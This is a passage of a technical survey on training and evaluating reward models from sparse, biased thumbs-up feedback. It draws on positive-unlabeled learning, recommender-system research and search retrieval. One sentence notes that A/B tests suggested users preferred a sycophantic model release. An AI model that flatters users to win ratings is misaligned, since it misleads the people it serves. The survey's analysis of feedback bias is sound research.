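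Under SCAR, the log leaves only one number undetermined, and the ranking doesn't depend on it, but when some good outputs are more likely to be rated than others, the log leaves a whole function undetermined, and therefore the ranking too. The log would be the same whether the terse fix and the friendly explanation had qualities of 0.8 and 0.4 or of 0.3 and 0.9. Wang and colleagues' division of implicit feedback into liking a response and being inclined to act has the same problem.

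Recording complaints as well as approvals doesn't remove the ambiguity, because two observed rates can't determine three unknowns: the share of responses that are good, the share of good responses that users approve, and the share of bad responses that they complain about. If 1% of responses on some topic get a thumbs-up and 1% get a thumbs-down, half of the responses may be good, with users rating 2% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones. Or 80% may be good, with users approving 1.25% of the good ones and complaining about 5% of the bad ones.

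In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) took a public dataset of model responses, treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, and simulated users who were more likely to rate some topics than others and more likely to rate bad responses than good ones. The plain average of the simulated ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that made only weak assumptions about response rates were still off by 22 to 33 points. Adding rough prior knowledge of how often users rate good and bad responses reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

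Morandi and Viswanathan argue that an operator can get this knowledge from the feedback channel without any labels. That seems too optimistic. A channel shows the ratio of complaints to approvals, which depends on quality as well as on users' habits. In the example above, the ratio is 1:1 in both cases, although users are equally likely to rate good and bad responses in one case and four times as likely to rate bad ones in the other. The improvement came from the added knowledge, so the result is only as reliable as that knowledge.

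### Assumptions that separate quality from propensity

A developer can assume that propensity depends on only a few known attributes, such as the topic and the turn number, even if quality depends on the whole text. Good responses with the same attributes then have the same propensity, so the methods for SCAR data apply within each group. The developer estimates a separate class prior for each group and combines the results.

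Each group needs its own assumption to make its class prior identifiable. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, propose assuming that every group contains some responses that are certain to be good. Their example is recognizing commercial web pages, where any page with a "buy" button is commercial whatever its other attributes. Code that passes its tests might serve the same purpose for programming answers, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for conversation.

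Splitting the data also leaves few ratings in each group, and every additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. Bekker and colleagues therefore fit one quality model and one propensity model to all of the data together, repeating three steps:

1. Use the current models to compute each unrated response's chance of being good, with the formula above.
2. Retrain the quality model with these chances as weights, entering each unrated response twice as in Elkan and Noto's method.
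3. Retrain the propensity model on the chosen attributes alone, weighting each response by its chance of being good.

On its own, the procedure can estimate a propensity of 1 for every response, which fits the log perfectly but counts every unrated response as bad. Bekker and Davis prevent this by shrinking the estimated propensities slightly in each round.

On eight standard datasets, with artificial propensities between 0.2 and 0.8, Bekker and colleagues found that this method ranked examples significantly better than counting unlabeled examples as negative or correcting for a single propensity. Counting unlabeled examples as negative sometimes beat the single-propensity correction. They explain that a method designed to get the total number of positives right can still be wrong about which examples are positive. This happened with the 182 factual answers and 18 chat replies. If ratings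 are uneven, a developer who corrects for the wrong mechanism may do worse than one who makes no correction.

These tests gave the method the correct list of attributes, which a developer would have to guess. If Meta's developers had modeled topic but overlooked farewells, the quality model would have given messages with "bye" higher quality scores because they attract hearts. The tests also used propensities between 0.2 and 0.8, which are hundreds of times higher than the rate at which Meta's users leave hearts.

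Another approach is to restrict the shape of the two functions. Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process*, assume that quality and propensity are each a logistic function of a weighted sum of features. They prove that their product then determines both functions, but not which one is quality, which leaves a single choice between (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8) for the whole dataset. To make that choice, they assume that propensity changes more gradually with the features, so the steeper function is quality.

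In their test, people had to classify pictures quickly as containing an animal or not. This method was 90% to 94% accurate, 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points better than counting unlabeled pictures as negative. Training on full labels gave 96%. The tie-breaking rule looks risky for chat. If a warm tone sharply raises the chance of a heart while quality varies more gently, the rule will treat warmth as quality. A large neural network also doesn't have the simple logistic form that the proof requires.

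*Recovering The Propensity Score From Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* proposes two sets of assumptions under which the propensity has a unique solution. To see how an assumption can do this, suppose every kind of response were either certainly good or certainly bad. Any kind with a rating would then have $q = 1$, and $g$ would be the propensity. People disagree about answer quality too often for this assumption to hold exactly, but it may be a reasonable approximation for arithmetic or code.

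A developer who only needs to separate good responses from bad ones may not need to estimate propensities. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues, 2025) replaces that step with a new assumption about how positives get their labels, and shows that this assumption is more general than several common ones. It reports better predictions and shorter running times than existing methods. But no cut-off can correct scores that rank a bad response above a good one. Any cut-off on the chance of a rating that accepts the terse fix will also accept the friendly explanation. A threshold method suits products where uneven rating distorts the scores but still leaves good responses above bad ones, and a developer can't tell from the log whether a product meets that condition.

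### Asking about randomly chosen responses

These assumptions concern users' behavior, which the developer doesn't control. Bekker and Davis point out that the propensity is known when one understands the selection mechanism, as when a hospital follows a fixed protocol for deciding whom to test. A developer can create such a mechanism by having the product pick responses at random, with a probability the developer sets, and ask users to rate them.

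An ordinary A/B test assigns users to models at random but lets them choose which responses to rate, so a model can win by getting more ratings. OpenAI's A/B tests before the April 2025 release suggested that users liked the sycophantic model.

Suppose the developer asks about 50 terse fixes and 50 friendly explanations, and every user answers. About 40 of the fixes and 20 of the explanations will be good. The difference of 40 percentage points has a standard error of about 9, so 100 answers are enough to show that the terse fixes are good more often, whereas even a million more voluntary ratings would still have indicated the opposite.

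With these answers, the developer can also use the voluntary ratings. The log shows fairly precisely that the chance of a voluntary rating is 0.08 for fixes and 0.12 for explanations. Dividing by the measured qualities of 0.8 and 0.4 gives propensities of 0.1 and 0.3, which the developer can use to weight the whole log. These propensities are rough because there are only 50 answers for each kind. The true values could plausibly be between 0.09 and 0.12 for fixes and between 0.22 and 0.46 for explanations. Even at the unfavorable ends of both ranges, the weighted ratings rank the fix first. The random ratings include bad marks as well as good ones, so the developer can also use doubly robust estimation with a known chance of being asked.

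The burden on users could be small. Asking about 1% of the 36,000 turns in Nam and colleagues' logs would have meant 360 requests, or about one per developer in nine weeks. If most had answered, they would have given more ratings than the 200 or so they gave without being asked.

The main uncertainty is whether people would answer. The closest evidence comes from *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), in which 11 participants tested an AI agent for genetic analysis and were supposed to submit feedback after each completed analysis. They submitted 96 pieces of feedback for 111 conversations, or 86%, and the lowest rate for any participant was 67%. Ordinary users, who wouldn't be following a study procedure, would probably answer much less often.

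When some users ignore a request for a rating, the original problem returns on a smaller scale, because those who answer may differ from those who don't. If 86% of users answer and 60% of their ratings are good, the share of good outputs must be between 52% and 66%, however the other users would have rated theirs. If only 10% answer, the range is 6% to 96%, and the developer is again relying on assumptions about who rates. Following up more persistently with a random subset of those who didn't answer would narrow the range, since their ratings can represent the rest.

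## What has recommendation research found about items nobody rated?

Recommender systems had the problem of unrated outputs long before language models did. An online shop or video service logs what each customer bought or watched, and nearly every combination of customer and item is missing. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) points out that a viewer who did not watch a show may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been busy when it aired. Researchers call the task of recommending from such a log *one-class collaborative filtering*, "one-class" because the log records only positive behavior and "collaborative" because the system learns about each person from what other people chose.

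The standard model is *matrix factorization*, which gives each user and each item a short vector of numbers and predicts a preference from how well the two vectors match. The vectors are too short to store the whole log, so viewers who watched many of the same shows get similar vectors. If one of them watched a certain documentary, its score rises for the others, even though the training data counts it as a negative for them. A recommender can therefore identify some items that a user would like but that were labeled as negatives.

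### Giving missing entries a lower weight

Discarding the missing entries doesn't work here. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009), in *BPR*, explain that a model trained only on positives has nothing to distinguish them from. Rong Pan and colleagues' *One-Class Collaborative Filtering* (2008) instead counts missing entries as negative but gives them less weight than clicks. Hu and colleagues developed a similar method in the same year and tested it on television viewing. Their model minimizes

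$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,\big(p_{ui} - x_u^{\top} y_i\big)^2, \qquad c_{ui} = 1 + \kappa\, r_{ui},$$

plus a penalty on large vectors. Here $x_u$ and $y_i$ are the vectors of user $u$ and program $i$, $r_{ui}$ is how many times the user watched the program, and $p_{ui}$ is 1 if the user watched any of it and 0 otherwise. The *confidence weight* $c_{ui}$ is 1 for an unwatched program. With $\kappa = 40$, a value that worked well, it is 41 for a program watched once in full. For the television data they used a logarithmic version, because some households recorded the same program for hundreds of hours.

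The data covered about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programs over four weeks, and 0.6% of the possible box-program pairs had any viewing. The system ranked all programs for each household, and Hu and colleagues checked where the following week's viewing fell in that ranking, leaving out programs the household had already watched. A random ranking would score 50%, and lower is better.

| Method | Average position in the ranking |
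|---|---|
| Most popular programs first | 16.46% |
| Programs similar to those already watched | 10.74% |
| Matrix factorization, predicting the amount watched | 13.40% |
| Matrix factorization, missing entries as 0, equal weights | 10.49% |
| Matrix factorization, missing entries as 0, confidence weights | 8.56% |

The row with equal weights shows the result of simply counting missing entries as bad, which already does better than ranking by popularity. Adding confidence weights moved the average newly watched program from about 1,780th place to about 1,460th. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't measure how many of the recommendations were bad, because nobody knows which unwatched programs the viewers would have disliked.

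Lowering the weight of missing entries may look like a correction for hidden positives, but a uniform weight can't correct their order. Suppose a viewer watches a program with probability $g$, and watched entries have weight $w$ while missing ones have weight 1. A model that could fit every entry separately would predict

$$\frac{wg}{wg + 1 - g},$$

which rises with $g$ for any $w$. The improvement in the television data therefore probably had two other causes. The weights grew with viewing time, so a series that a household watched every week counted more than one it flicked past. And a model with 100 numbers per program can't fit every entry, so the weights determine which errors it makes.

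Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, account for *exposure*, the chance that a user came across an item, which a uniform weight ignores. They model the chance of a click as exposure times the chance that the item is relevant to the user. This is the product $g = eq$ from the previous section, with exposure as the rating propensity. Suppose 50% of viewers come across a hit show and 20% of all viewers would like it, while 10% come across a niche documentary that 60% of all viewers would like. The chances of a view are 0.10 and 0.06, so every uniform weight ranks the hit first, even though more viewers would like the documentary.

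An earlier method, exposure matrix factorization, weights each unclicked item by the chance that the user saw it and passed it over. That chance is 0.44 for an unclicked hit and 0.04 for an unclicked documentary, so the unclicked hit gets about ten times as much weight. If the exposure estimates are right, a fully flexible model would learn the correct values of 20% for the hit and 60% for the documentary. But the hit has five times the documentary's total weight in the loss, so a small model will fit popular items at the expense of rare ones. Saito and colleagues object to the method for this reason.

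### Ranking clicked items above unclicked ones

Rendle and colleagues saw a deeper problem with labeling missing entries as 0, which is that the system will later have to rank exactly those items. A model flexible enough to fit the training data perfectly would give them all 0 and could not rank them. Models trained this way can rank the items only because limits on their flexibility prevent a perfect fit.

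Their alternative, *Bayesian personalized ranking* (BPR), trains on pairs. It repeatedly draws a user $u$, an item $i$ that the user clicked and an item $j$ that the user did not click, and takes a step to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat x_{ui} - \hat x_{uj}\big),$$

where $\hat x_{ui}$ is the predicted score. Apart from a penalty on large parameters, this is the loss for training a reward model on comparisons, with the clicked item as the winner. BPR never compares two unclicked items directly, so their order depends on what the model has learned from other users.

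Rendle and colleagues tested BPR on purchases by 10,000 customers of an online shop with 4,000 products, and on ratings of 5,000 films by 10,000 Netflix subscribers. They hid one choice per user and measured how often the model scored it above items the user had never chosen. BPR beat weighted matrix factorization on both datasets. On Netflix, it did about as well with 8 numbers per film as the weighted method did with 128.

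Rendle and colleagues removed the star scores from the Netflix data, so a film that a subscriber gave one star counts as a positive. The test therefore measures which films people rate rather than which ones they like. Which films people rate depends heavily on popularity, so a single ranking for all users could reach an AUC of 0.88.

Hidden positives enter BPR when the sampler draws a good unclicked item as $j$. The shop's customers bought 43 products each on average. If a typical customer would have liked 200 of the 4,000, then 157 of the 3,957 unbought products are hidden positives, or 4%. The loser would be a good product in about one pair in 25, compared with about one in three in the 1,000-response example. By the AUC formula for random ratings, a perfect model would still have a measured AUC of 0.98. Treating unclicked items as worse does little damage when people would like only a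 small share of the catalog.

When a system selects difficult negatives, a larger share of them are hidden positives. Many recommenders select *hard negatives*, unclicked items with high scores, because they produce larger training updates. Suppose a system draws 20 unclicked items from the same shop and uses the one with the highest score. If its scores are accurate, that item will be a hidden positive whenever the 20 include at least one, which happens 56% of the time. As the model improves, its hard negatives are more likely to be hidden positives.

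Random sampling doesn't remove differences in exposure either. With enough data, BPR ranks the hit above the documentary, because the comparison loss recovers the order of $g$. An unbiased variant multiplies the loss on each pair of items by

$$\frac{s_i}{e_i}\Big(1-\frac{s_j}{e_j}\Big),$$

where $s$ is 1 for a clicked item and $e$ is its exposure. If clicks on the two items are independent, this weight averages $q_i(1-q_j)$, the chance that the user likes $i$ and not $j$.

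For an unclicked $j$ the weight is still $1/e_i$, so a hidden positive counts fully as a loser. The correction comes from the negative weights on pairs in which the user clicked both items. If both exposures are 0.1, the weight is $10 \times (1-10) = -90$. Dropping these pairs would make training more stable but remove the correction for hidden positives. Ren, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, aim for unbiased pairwise training without a variance control that reintroduces bias.

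### Ratings of randomly chosen songs

Most of these tests predict future clicks from past clicks, and the same exposure and rating habits affect both. Yahoo! collected better evidence in 2006 from users of LaunchCast, its internet radio service. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, asked participants to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. They compared these ratings with those the same people had given while listening normally.

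Four-star and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs than among those people chose to rate. The difference came from which songs people had rated, not from how they answered in the study. In the about 1,700 cases where someone had rated the same song in both settings, the two ratings agreed well. Using the random ratings as a reference, Marlin and colleagues could estimate how likely a user was to rate a song voluntarily, given what the user thought of it.

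| User's opinion of the song | Chance of a voluntary rating |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

A five-star song was 16 times as likely to have a rating as a one-star song, but a missing rating is weak evidence that a user disliked a song. Users left 98.6% of one-star songs and 77.5% of five-star songs unrated, so a missing rating raises the odds of one star against five by a factor of only 1.27. If "good" means four or five stars, SCAR fails, because users rated five-star songs 3.6 times as often as four-star songs. This failure still preserves the ranking, since users were generally more likely to rate better songs.

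Marlin and colleagues then trained two models on about 218,000 voluntary ratings and tested them on the ratings of random songs. The standard model ignored the reasons for missing ratings, and its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. The other model, which included the chances in the table, was off by 0.71 stars, or 41% less. Making the standard model more complex slightly increased its error on the random songs because it fitted the unrepresentative voluntary ratings more closely.

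The chances in the table came from 400 participants outside the test group. Their 4,000 random ratings, together with their voluntary ones, were enough to correct predictions for 5,000 other users. When Marlin and colleagues instead had the model learn these chances from the voluntary ratings, it still beat the standard model but remained far from 0.71, even with the good estimates as a starting assumption. The model tended to fit the data by treating almost every missing rating as a two, an example of the ambiguity described in the previous section.

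A follow-up shows that the choice of test set can reverse a conclusion. In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, Marlin and Zemel (2009) trained five models on voluntary ratings, then tested each on held-out voluntary ratings and on 54,000 ratings of randomly selected songs. On the randomly selected songs, the two models that accounted for missing data were best at both predicting scores and ranking songs. On the voluntary ratings, a standard model predicted scores significantly better than both and ranked songs equally well. A developer with only voluntary ratings would have rejected the models that work best on songs the user has not chosen, which are the songs a recommender has to score.

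### Tests of propensity weights

Ordinary propensity weighting of star ratings is simpler than modeling the missing data. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) tested whether it can recover a recommender's true accuracy. They filled in every missing rating in a film dataset to have a complete set to treat as true, then revealed about 5% of the ratings, favoring high ones. They used this sample to evaluate sets of predictions with deliberate errors.

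| Deliberate error | True average error (stars) | Estimate from revealed ratings | Estimate with propensity weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some 1-star films predicted as 5 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| The same number of 4-star films predicted as 5 | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |
| Every film predicted as 3 or 4 | 1.320 | 0.387 | 1.314 |

Recommending one-star films as favorites is a worse mistake than overrating four-star films, but the unweighted estimate made it look much better because the sample contained few one-star ratings. Propensity weights ranked the two mistakes correctly, and the weighted estimate's random error was far smaller than the bias the weights removed.

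This experiment used the true propensities. Schnabel and colleagues also report substantially better predictions on real data, where they had to estimate the propensities, and argue that the method loses accuracy only gradually when the estimates are somewhat wrong. Uneven propensities weaken their guarantee even when the developer knows them exactly. Their bound on the size of the error is 3.6 times larger when half the ratings have a 9% chance of being observed and half have a 1% chance than when every rating has a 5% chance, although both cases give the same number of ratings on average.

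Unlike star ratings, click logs don't include bad scores. Saito and colleagues therefore weighted clicks by inverse exposure and clipped the largest weights. On real and partly simulated data, their method clearly outperformed confidence weighting and exposure matrix factorization, especially on rare items. This fits the theory because rare items have the lowest exposure and uniform weights produce the largest errors on them.

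Ratings of randomly chosen items are a better test than held-out clicks, but they also have limits. *Debias Can be Unreliable* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) treats the evaluation of corrected recommenders as a source of bias. This bias can arise, for example, when a radio service plays each user's top 10 songs out of 1,000 but is tested on ten random songs. On average, only 0.1 of those ten songs are in the user's top 10, so the test mostly measures the order of songs that the service would never play.

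### A class between positive and negative

Recent methods try to use unclicked items without deciding that each is good or bad. Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Unlocking the Hidden Treasures*, added a third, neutral class in 2024. Their *positive-neutral-negative* method has three parts:

1. Train with BPR, using a high-scoring unclicked item as the loser, until the model has a rough idea of each user's taste.
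2. Label the unclicked items with the lowest scores as negative, taking as many as the user has clicks. All other unclicked items are neutral.
3. Train the model to score the average clicked item above the average neutral one, and the average neutral item above the average negative one, with extra terms that keep the groups apart.

The weight moves from the first part to the others as the model gets better at recognizing the user's known choices. The method is a cautious form of pseudo-labeling. On Gowalla, where people recorded the places they visited, the average user had 34 visits among 41,000 places, so the method would label 34 places negative and leave nearly 41,000 neutral. It needs no estimate of the class prior, but setting the number of negatives equal to the number of clicks is arbitrary.

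Zhao and colleagues added the method to four recommendation models and tested each on four datasets. In 15 of the 16 combinations, average scores rose by 3% to 30%. The next table compares the method, on the simplest model, with plain BPR and the best of five methods that have no neutral class and mostly improve the choice of negatives. The measure is the share of a user's held-out choices that appear in the top 20 recommendations.

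| Dataset | Plain BPR | Best method without a neutral class | With a neutral class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.274 |
| Gowalla (places) | 0.139 | 0.176 | 0.179 |
| Yelp (restaurants and bars) | 0.072 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Foursquare (places) | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.047 |

On the last three datasets, choosing better negatives alone achieves 88% to 99% of the improvement over plain BPR. The neutral class comes with a sizable further gain only on MovieLens. Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, but this doesn't isolate the contribution of the neutral class. For example, without the ranking part, the Gowalla score fell to 0.015, far below plain BPR, so the removal must have broken the model.

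In a more direct test, Zhao and colleagues relabeled a random 10% of known choices as negative on Yelp and Foursquare. The neutral-class method held up best, and a method that uses a very large number of negatives did worst. This supports the idea that treating negatives cautiously protects against false negatives. However, the relabeled items were chosen at random, and all of these tests used held-out choices rather than ratings of randomly selected items, so they don't show that the method corrects for uneven exposure.

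### From catalogs to generated responses

The Yahoo! results apply most directly to language models because they concern how people give ratings. A test on volunteered thumbs-up ratings can make the wrong reward model look better, just as the voluntary song ratings did with recommenders. A small random sample can also help a lot, since 4,000 random ratings were enough to correct a log more than fifty times as large.

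Recommenders can learn each item's propensity to be rated because items recur. Every song in the Yahoo! study had at least 500 earlier ratings, and the better of Marlin and Zemel's two missing-data models gave each song its own propensity. A generated response usually appears once, to one person, so a developer has to estimate its propensity from features such as topic and tone. There are also no other users' clicks on the same text to show that an unrated response was good, only ratings of similar texts. Short suggestions like those of OPPO's assistant may be an exception if many users make the same queries.

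Exposure is easier to establish for language models, but less informative. Large recommenders often work in two stages. According to *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Biased Continuous Feedback* (2023), the retrieval stage treats all items without a click as potential negatives, while the ranking stage uses only items that the user was shown and ignored. The developer of a chat product also knows which responses were displayed. But in Saito and colleagues' model, users click on every relevant item they see. Every displayed response without a rating would then be bad, which can't be right for Google's coding assistant, because its users rarely rate anything.

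Whether a displayed response gets rated depends on the user's willingness to rate it. In the Yahoo! study's survey, 94% of users said they "very often" rated songs they loved when they heard them, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Hated songs still had few ratings in the log, probably because LaunchCast adapted to its users' tastes and seldom played them. If chat users behave similarly and can give both thumbs-up and thumbs-down, middling responses will be overrepresented among the unrated ones.

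Recommendation differs from language modeling most in how many unrated items are good. BPR can treat every unclicked product as worse than a clicked one because a customer wants few of the thousands in a shop. A language model writes each response for the person who asked, and a strong model's responses are mostly good. A shop can add products for years without its customers wanting a larger share of them, whereas developers train a language model to raise its share of good responses. Counting unrated responses as bad therefore creates more false labels as the model improves.

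## What have text classification and search found about unjudged texts?

Text classification allows a cleaner test than recommendation does. Researchers can take a collection in which every text has a known topic, hide some of the labels, treat the texts without labels as negatives, and compare the resulting classifier with one trained on all the labels. In search, most texts have no label, but researchers have later judged some of the texts that were used as negatives in training.

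### Newswire stories and newsgroup posts

In *Building Text Classifiers Using Positive and Unlabeled Examples*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2003) used two standard collections, Reuters newswire stories and posts from 20 online newsgroups. They took each of ten Reuters topics, and each newsgroup, in turn as the positive class. They kept the labels on 10% to 90% of the positive training texts and mixed the remaining positives with the negatives.

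Most methods of the time first found unlabeled texts that were almost certainly negative, then trained a classifier on the positives and these reliable negatives. One way to find reliable negatives is to move 15% of the known positives, called "spies", into the unlabeled set, train a classifier, and use the spies' scores to set a threshold below which a text counts as negative.

Liu and colleagues compared 16 two-step combinations with two methods that count every unlabeled text as negative. One was naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on how often each word appears in each class. The other was their own biased support vector machine (SVM), which penalizes errors on known positives 10 to 200 times as heavily as errors on unlabeled texts. The table gives F scores, which are high only if a classifier finds most of the positives and accepts few negatives.

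| Method | Reuters, 70% of positives hidden | Reuters, 30% hidden | Newsgroups, 70% hidden | Newsgroups, 30% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, unlabeled as negative | 0.699 | 0.687 | 0.674 | 0.717 |
| S-EM (two-step, with naive Bayes) | 0.659 | 0.667 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| Best of the 16 two-step combinations | 0.780 | 0.845 | 0.689 | 0.774 |
| Biased SVM, unlabeled as negative | 0.785 | 0.856 | 0.742 | 0.805 |

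With full labels, naive Bayes scored 0.670 on Reuters and 0.709 on the newsgroups, so hiding 70% of the positives did little or no harm. The share of false labels was small. A newsgroup has about 700 training posts, so hiding 70% of them puts 490 positives among 13,300 true negatives. These make up 3.6% of the unlabeled set and barely change the word frequencies of the negative class.

An ordinary SVM did so poorly with the same labels that Liu and colleagues left it out of their tables. In the positive newsgroup, 490 posts are labeled "negative" and only 210 "positive", so a classifier that weights every example equally tends to reject the whole group. The biased SVM corrects this by giving the known positives extra weight. It beat every two-step combination without a step to identify which unlabeled texts were really negative.

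Two-step methods could also fail badly. With only 10% of the Reuters positives labeled, PEBL, one such method, scored 0.001, while naive Bayes scored 0.514. PEBL repeatedly retrains an SVM and moves more unlabeled texts into the negative set. Once that set includes many texts that are actually positive, later classifiers reject similar texts.

Lee and Liu (2003), in *Learning with Positive and Unlabeled Examples Using Weighted Logistic Regression*, also counted unlabeled texts as negative, but gave the labeled and unlabeled sets equal total weight. They had no confirmed negatives for choosing settings, so they used a measure that needs none: the square of recall (the share of positives that the classifier accepts) divided by the share of all texts that it accepts. By Bayes' rule,

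$$\frac{\text{recall}^2}{\Pr(\text{accept})} = \frac{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\alpha},$$

where precision is the share of accepted texts that are positive. Since $\alpha$ is the same for every classifier, the one with the highest value also has the highest product of precision and recall. The useful classifier from the 1,000-response example gets $0.81/0.48 = 1.69$, and one that accepts everything gets 1.

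On the newsgroups, the average F score was 0.762 with full labels, 0.754 with 30% of the positives hidden and 0.659 with 70% hidden. Hiding positives both removes known positives and adds false negatives. Lee and Liu separated the two effects by removing 70% of the positives from training altogether, which gave 0.720. Of the 0.103 loss, about 0.04 came from having fewer known positives and about 0.06 from the false negatives.

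### Protein records

Those experiments hid labels artificially, but Elkan and Noto also tested their methods on a database with real omissions. The positives were the 2,453 records in TCDB, a specialist database of proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes. The unlabeled set was a random sample of 4,906 other records from SwissProt, a general protein database. A manual check had found that 348 of these belonged in TCDB, so Elkan and Noto could compare each method with training on the true labels. All four methods used a linear SVM and ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set.

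| Method | Accuracy | F1 score | AUC | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels for all records | 0.9600 | 0.9472 | 0.9912 | 1 |
| Unlabeled as negative, scores divided by $c$ | 0.9497 | 0.9308 | 0.9895 | 1 |
| Each unlabeled record entered twice, with weights | 0.9568 | 0.9422 | 0.9899 | 2 |
| Biased SVM | 0.9465 | 0.9279 | 0.9895 | 621 |

Dividing by $c$ doesn't change the order of the scores, so 0.9895 is also the AUC of counting unlabeled records as negative. This is 0.0017 lower than the AUC with full labels. Of the 2,801 true positives, 88% were labeled, so the correct cut-off was 0.44 instead of 0.5. Elkan and Noto did not test the 0.5 cut-off, but it would probably have done little harm at this label frequency.

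The differences are larger at the cut-offs an expert might use. If a curator will look through 100 false positives, the biased SVM misses 9.6% of the true positives and the double-weighting method misses 7.6%, a difference of 55 records. The biased SVM also took hundreds of times longer to train because it must search for good weights, while the other methods calculate theirs.

The cut-off matters much more when a larger share of positives is hidden. In *Positive Unlabeled Learning via Wrapper-Based Adaptive Sampling*, Yang, Liu and Yang (2017) hid the labels of randomly chosen positives in a breast-cancer dataset with 239 positives and 444 negatives. This is medical data rather than text, but the labels are complete and the classes are easy to separate. An SVM had an F1 score of 95.5 out of 100 with full labels, 57.4 with half of the positives hidden and counted as negative, and 11.4 with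 two-thirds hidden. In the last case, it found 6.5% of the positives and classified no negatives as positive.

This is the same cut-off problem, because even a certain positive scores only about 0.5 when half of the positive labels are hidden and 0.33 when two-thirds are. The labels were missing at random, so the ranking may still have been good. Yang and colleagues did not report AUC, partly because corrections of this kind often leave the ranking unchanged.

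Their own method repeatedly trains a classifier and draws new negatives from the unlabeled set, choosing examples that look positive less often. It restored the F1 score to about 95 at both levels of hidden positives. On a harder dataset of sonar signals with half of the positives hidden, it reached 67.0, compared with 80.9 with full labels and 36.8 when unlabeled examples were counted as negative.

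### Claims that annotators missed

Part of fact-checking is finding statements that deserve a check. Annotators disagree about which ones do, so some of them can go unmarked. In *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning*, Wright and Augenstein (2020) treated the unmarked statements in three datasets as unlabeled and used BERT, a 2018 language model, as the classifier.

Wright and Augenstein's *positive unlabelled conversion* starts with Elkan and Noto's double weighting and estimates the class prior. It then gives the unlabeled statements with the highest weights a firm positive pseudo-label, until the share of positives matches the estimate.

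On Wikipedia, sentences with a citation were the positives and sentences without one were unlabeled. The test was to recognize sentences that editors had flagged as needing a citation. The F1 score rose from 81.0 with the simple method to 81.4 with double weighting and 81.8 with conversion. These scores are averages over 15 training runs that varied by 1.0 to 1.5 points, so the gain is not clearly larger than chance variation.

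The evidence is stronger for recognizing rumors in 5,802 tweets about breaking news. Both corrections raised the score from 65.0 to 66.6, and double weighting reached 67.2 when the model had first trained on Wikipedia with the same correction. Training first on Wikipedia without a correction gave 65.1.

In both datasets, the corrected models found more positives but were slightly less precise. On the tweets, conversion raised recall from 60.8% to 65.3% and lowered precision from 69.9% to 68.1%. A lower cut-off on the ordinary classifier would also have traded precision for recall, but the comparison doesn't include one, so it is unclear how much the correction itself contributed.

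The third dataset contained 2,602 statements from political speeches, and the simple method of counting unmarked statements as negative performed best on it. Its mean average precision, which is higher when marked statements rank near the top, was 33.0, compared with 26.7 for conversion and 18.8 for double weighting.

This is surprising, because the speeches had the most missing labels. Two experts relabeled the 100 statements that the conversion models ranked highest in each dataset. Only about a third of the political statements they judged worth checking had been marked originally, compared with over 80% for Wikipedia and Twitter. In one speech, only one of two very similar claims about low unemployment was marked.

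Wright and Augenstein attribute the result to inconsistent labels, since fact-checking organizations may mark only certain kinds of claim, such as those most likely to be false. That would break the assumption that marked claims are typical of all claims worth checking. The test also used the original marks as the truth, so a model that correctly found a missed claim was scored as wrong. The result is therefore good evidence that the simple method predicts which claims these organizations mark, but weaker evidence that it is better at finding claims worth checking.

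### Search passages used as negatives

MS MARCO, a dataset used to train search engines, has an even larger unjudged set. It contains about 500,000 training questions from Microsoft's Bing and 8.8 million web passages, and an average of 1.1 passages per question are marked as relevant. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, explain that annotators saw ten candidate passages and marked one that contained an answer. They did not have to mark every passage that contained an answer, or choose the best one.

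A *dense retriever* turns questions and passages into vectors and returns the passages closest to the question. Training minimizes

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum_j e^{s_j^-}},$$

where $s^+$ is the similarity score of the marked passage and the $s_j^-$ are the scores of passages that serve as negatives. With a single negative this is the Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models, with the marked passage as the winner.

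Random negatives are almost always correct. Even if 100 of 8.8 million passages answer a question, a random draw picks one of them once in 88,000 tries on average. But random passages are usually about a different topic, so the retriever learns little from them. As in recommendation, developers therefore add hard negatives, which are unmarked passages that a retriever ranks near the top for the question.

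In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) examined the top-ranked unmarked passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% were relevant. They also measured the effect of training with such passages as negatives. To compute the score, they took one divided by the marked passage's rank for each question, or zero if it was not in the top ten, then averaged these values and multiplied by 100.

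| Negatives in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Random passages | 33.3 |
| Random passages and unfiltered hard negatives | 26.0 |
| Random passages and filtered hard negatives | 36.4 |

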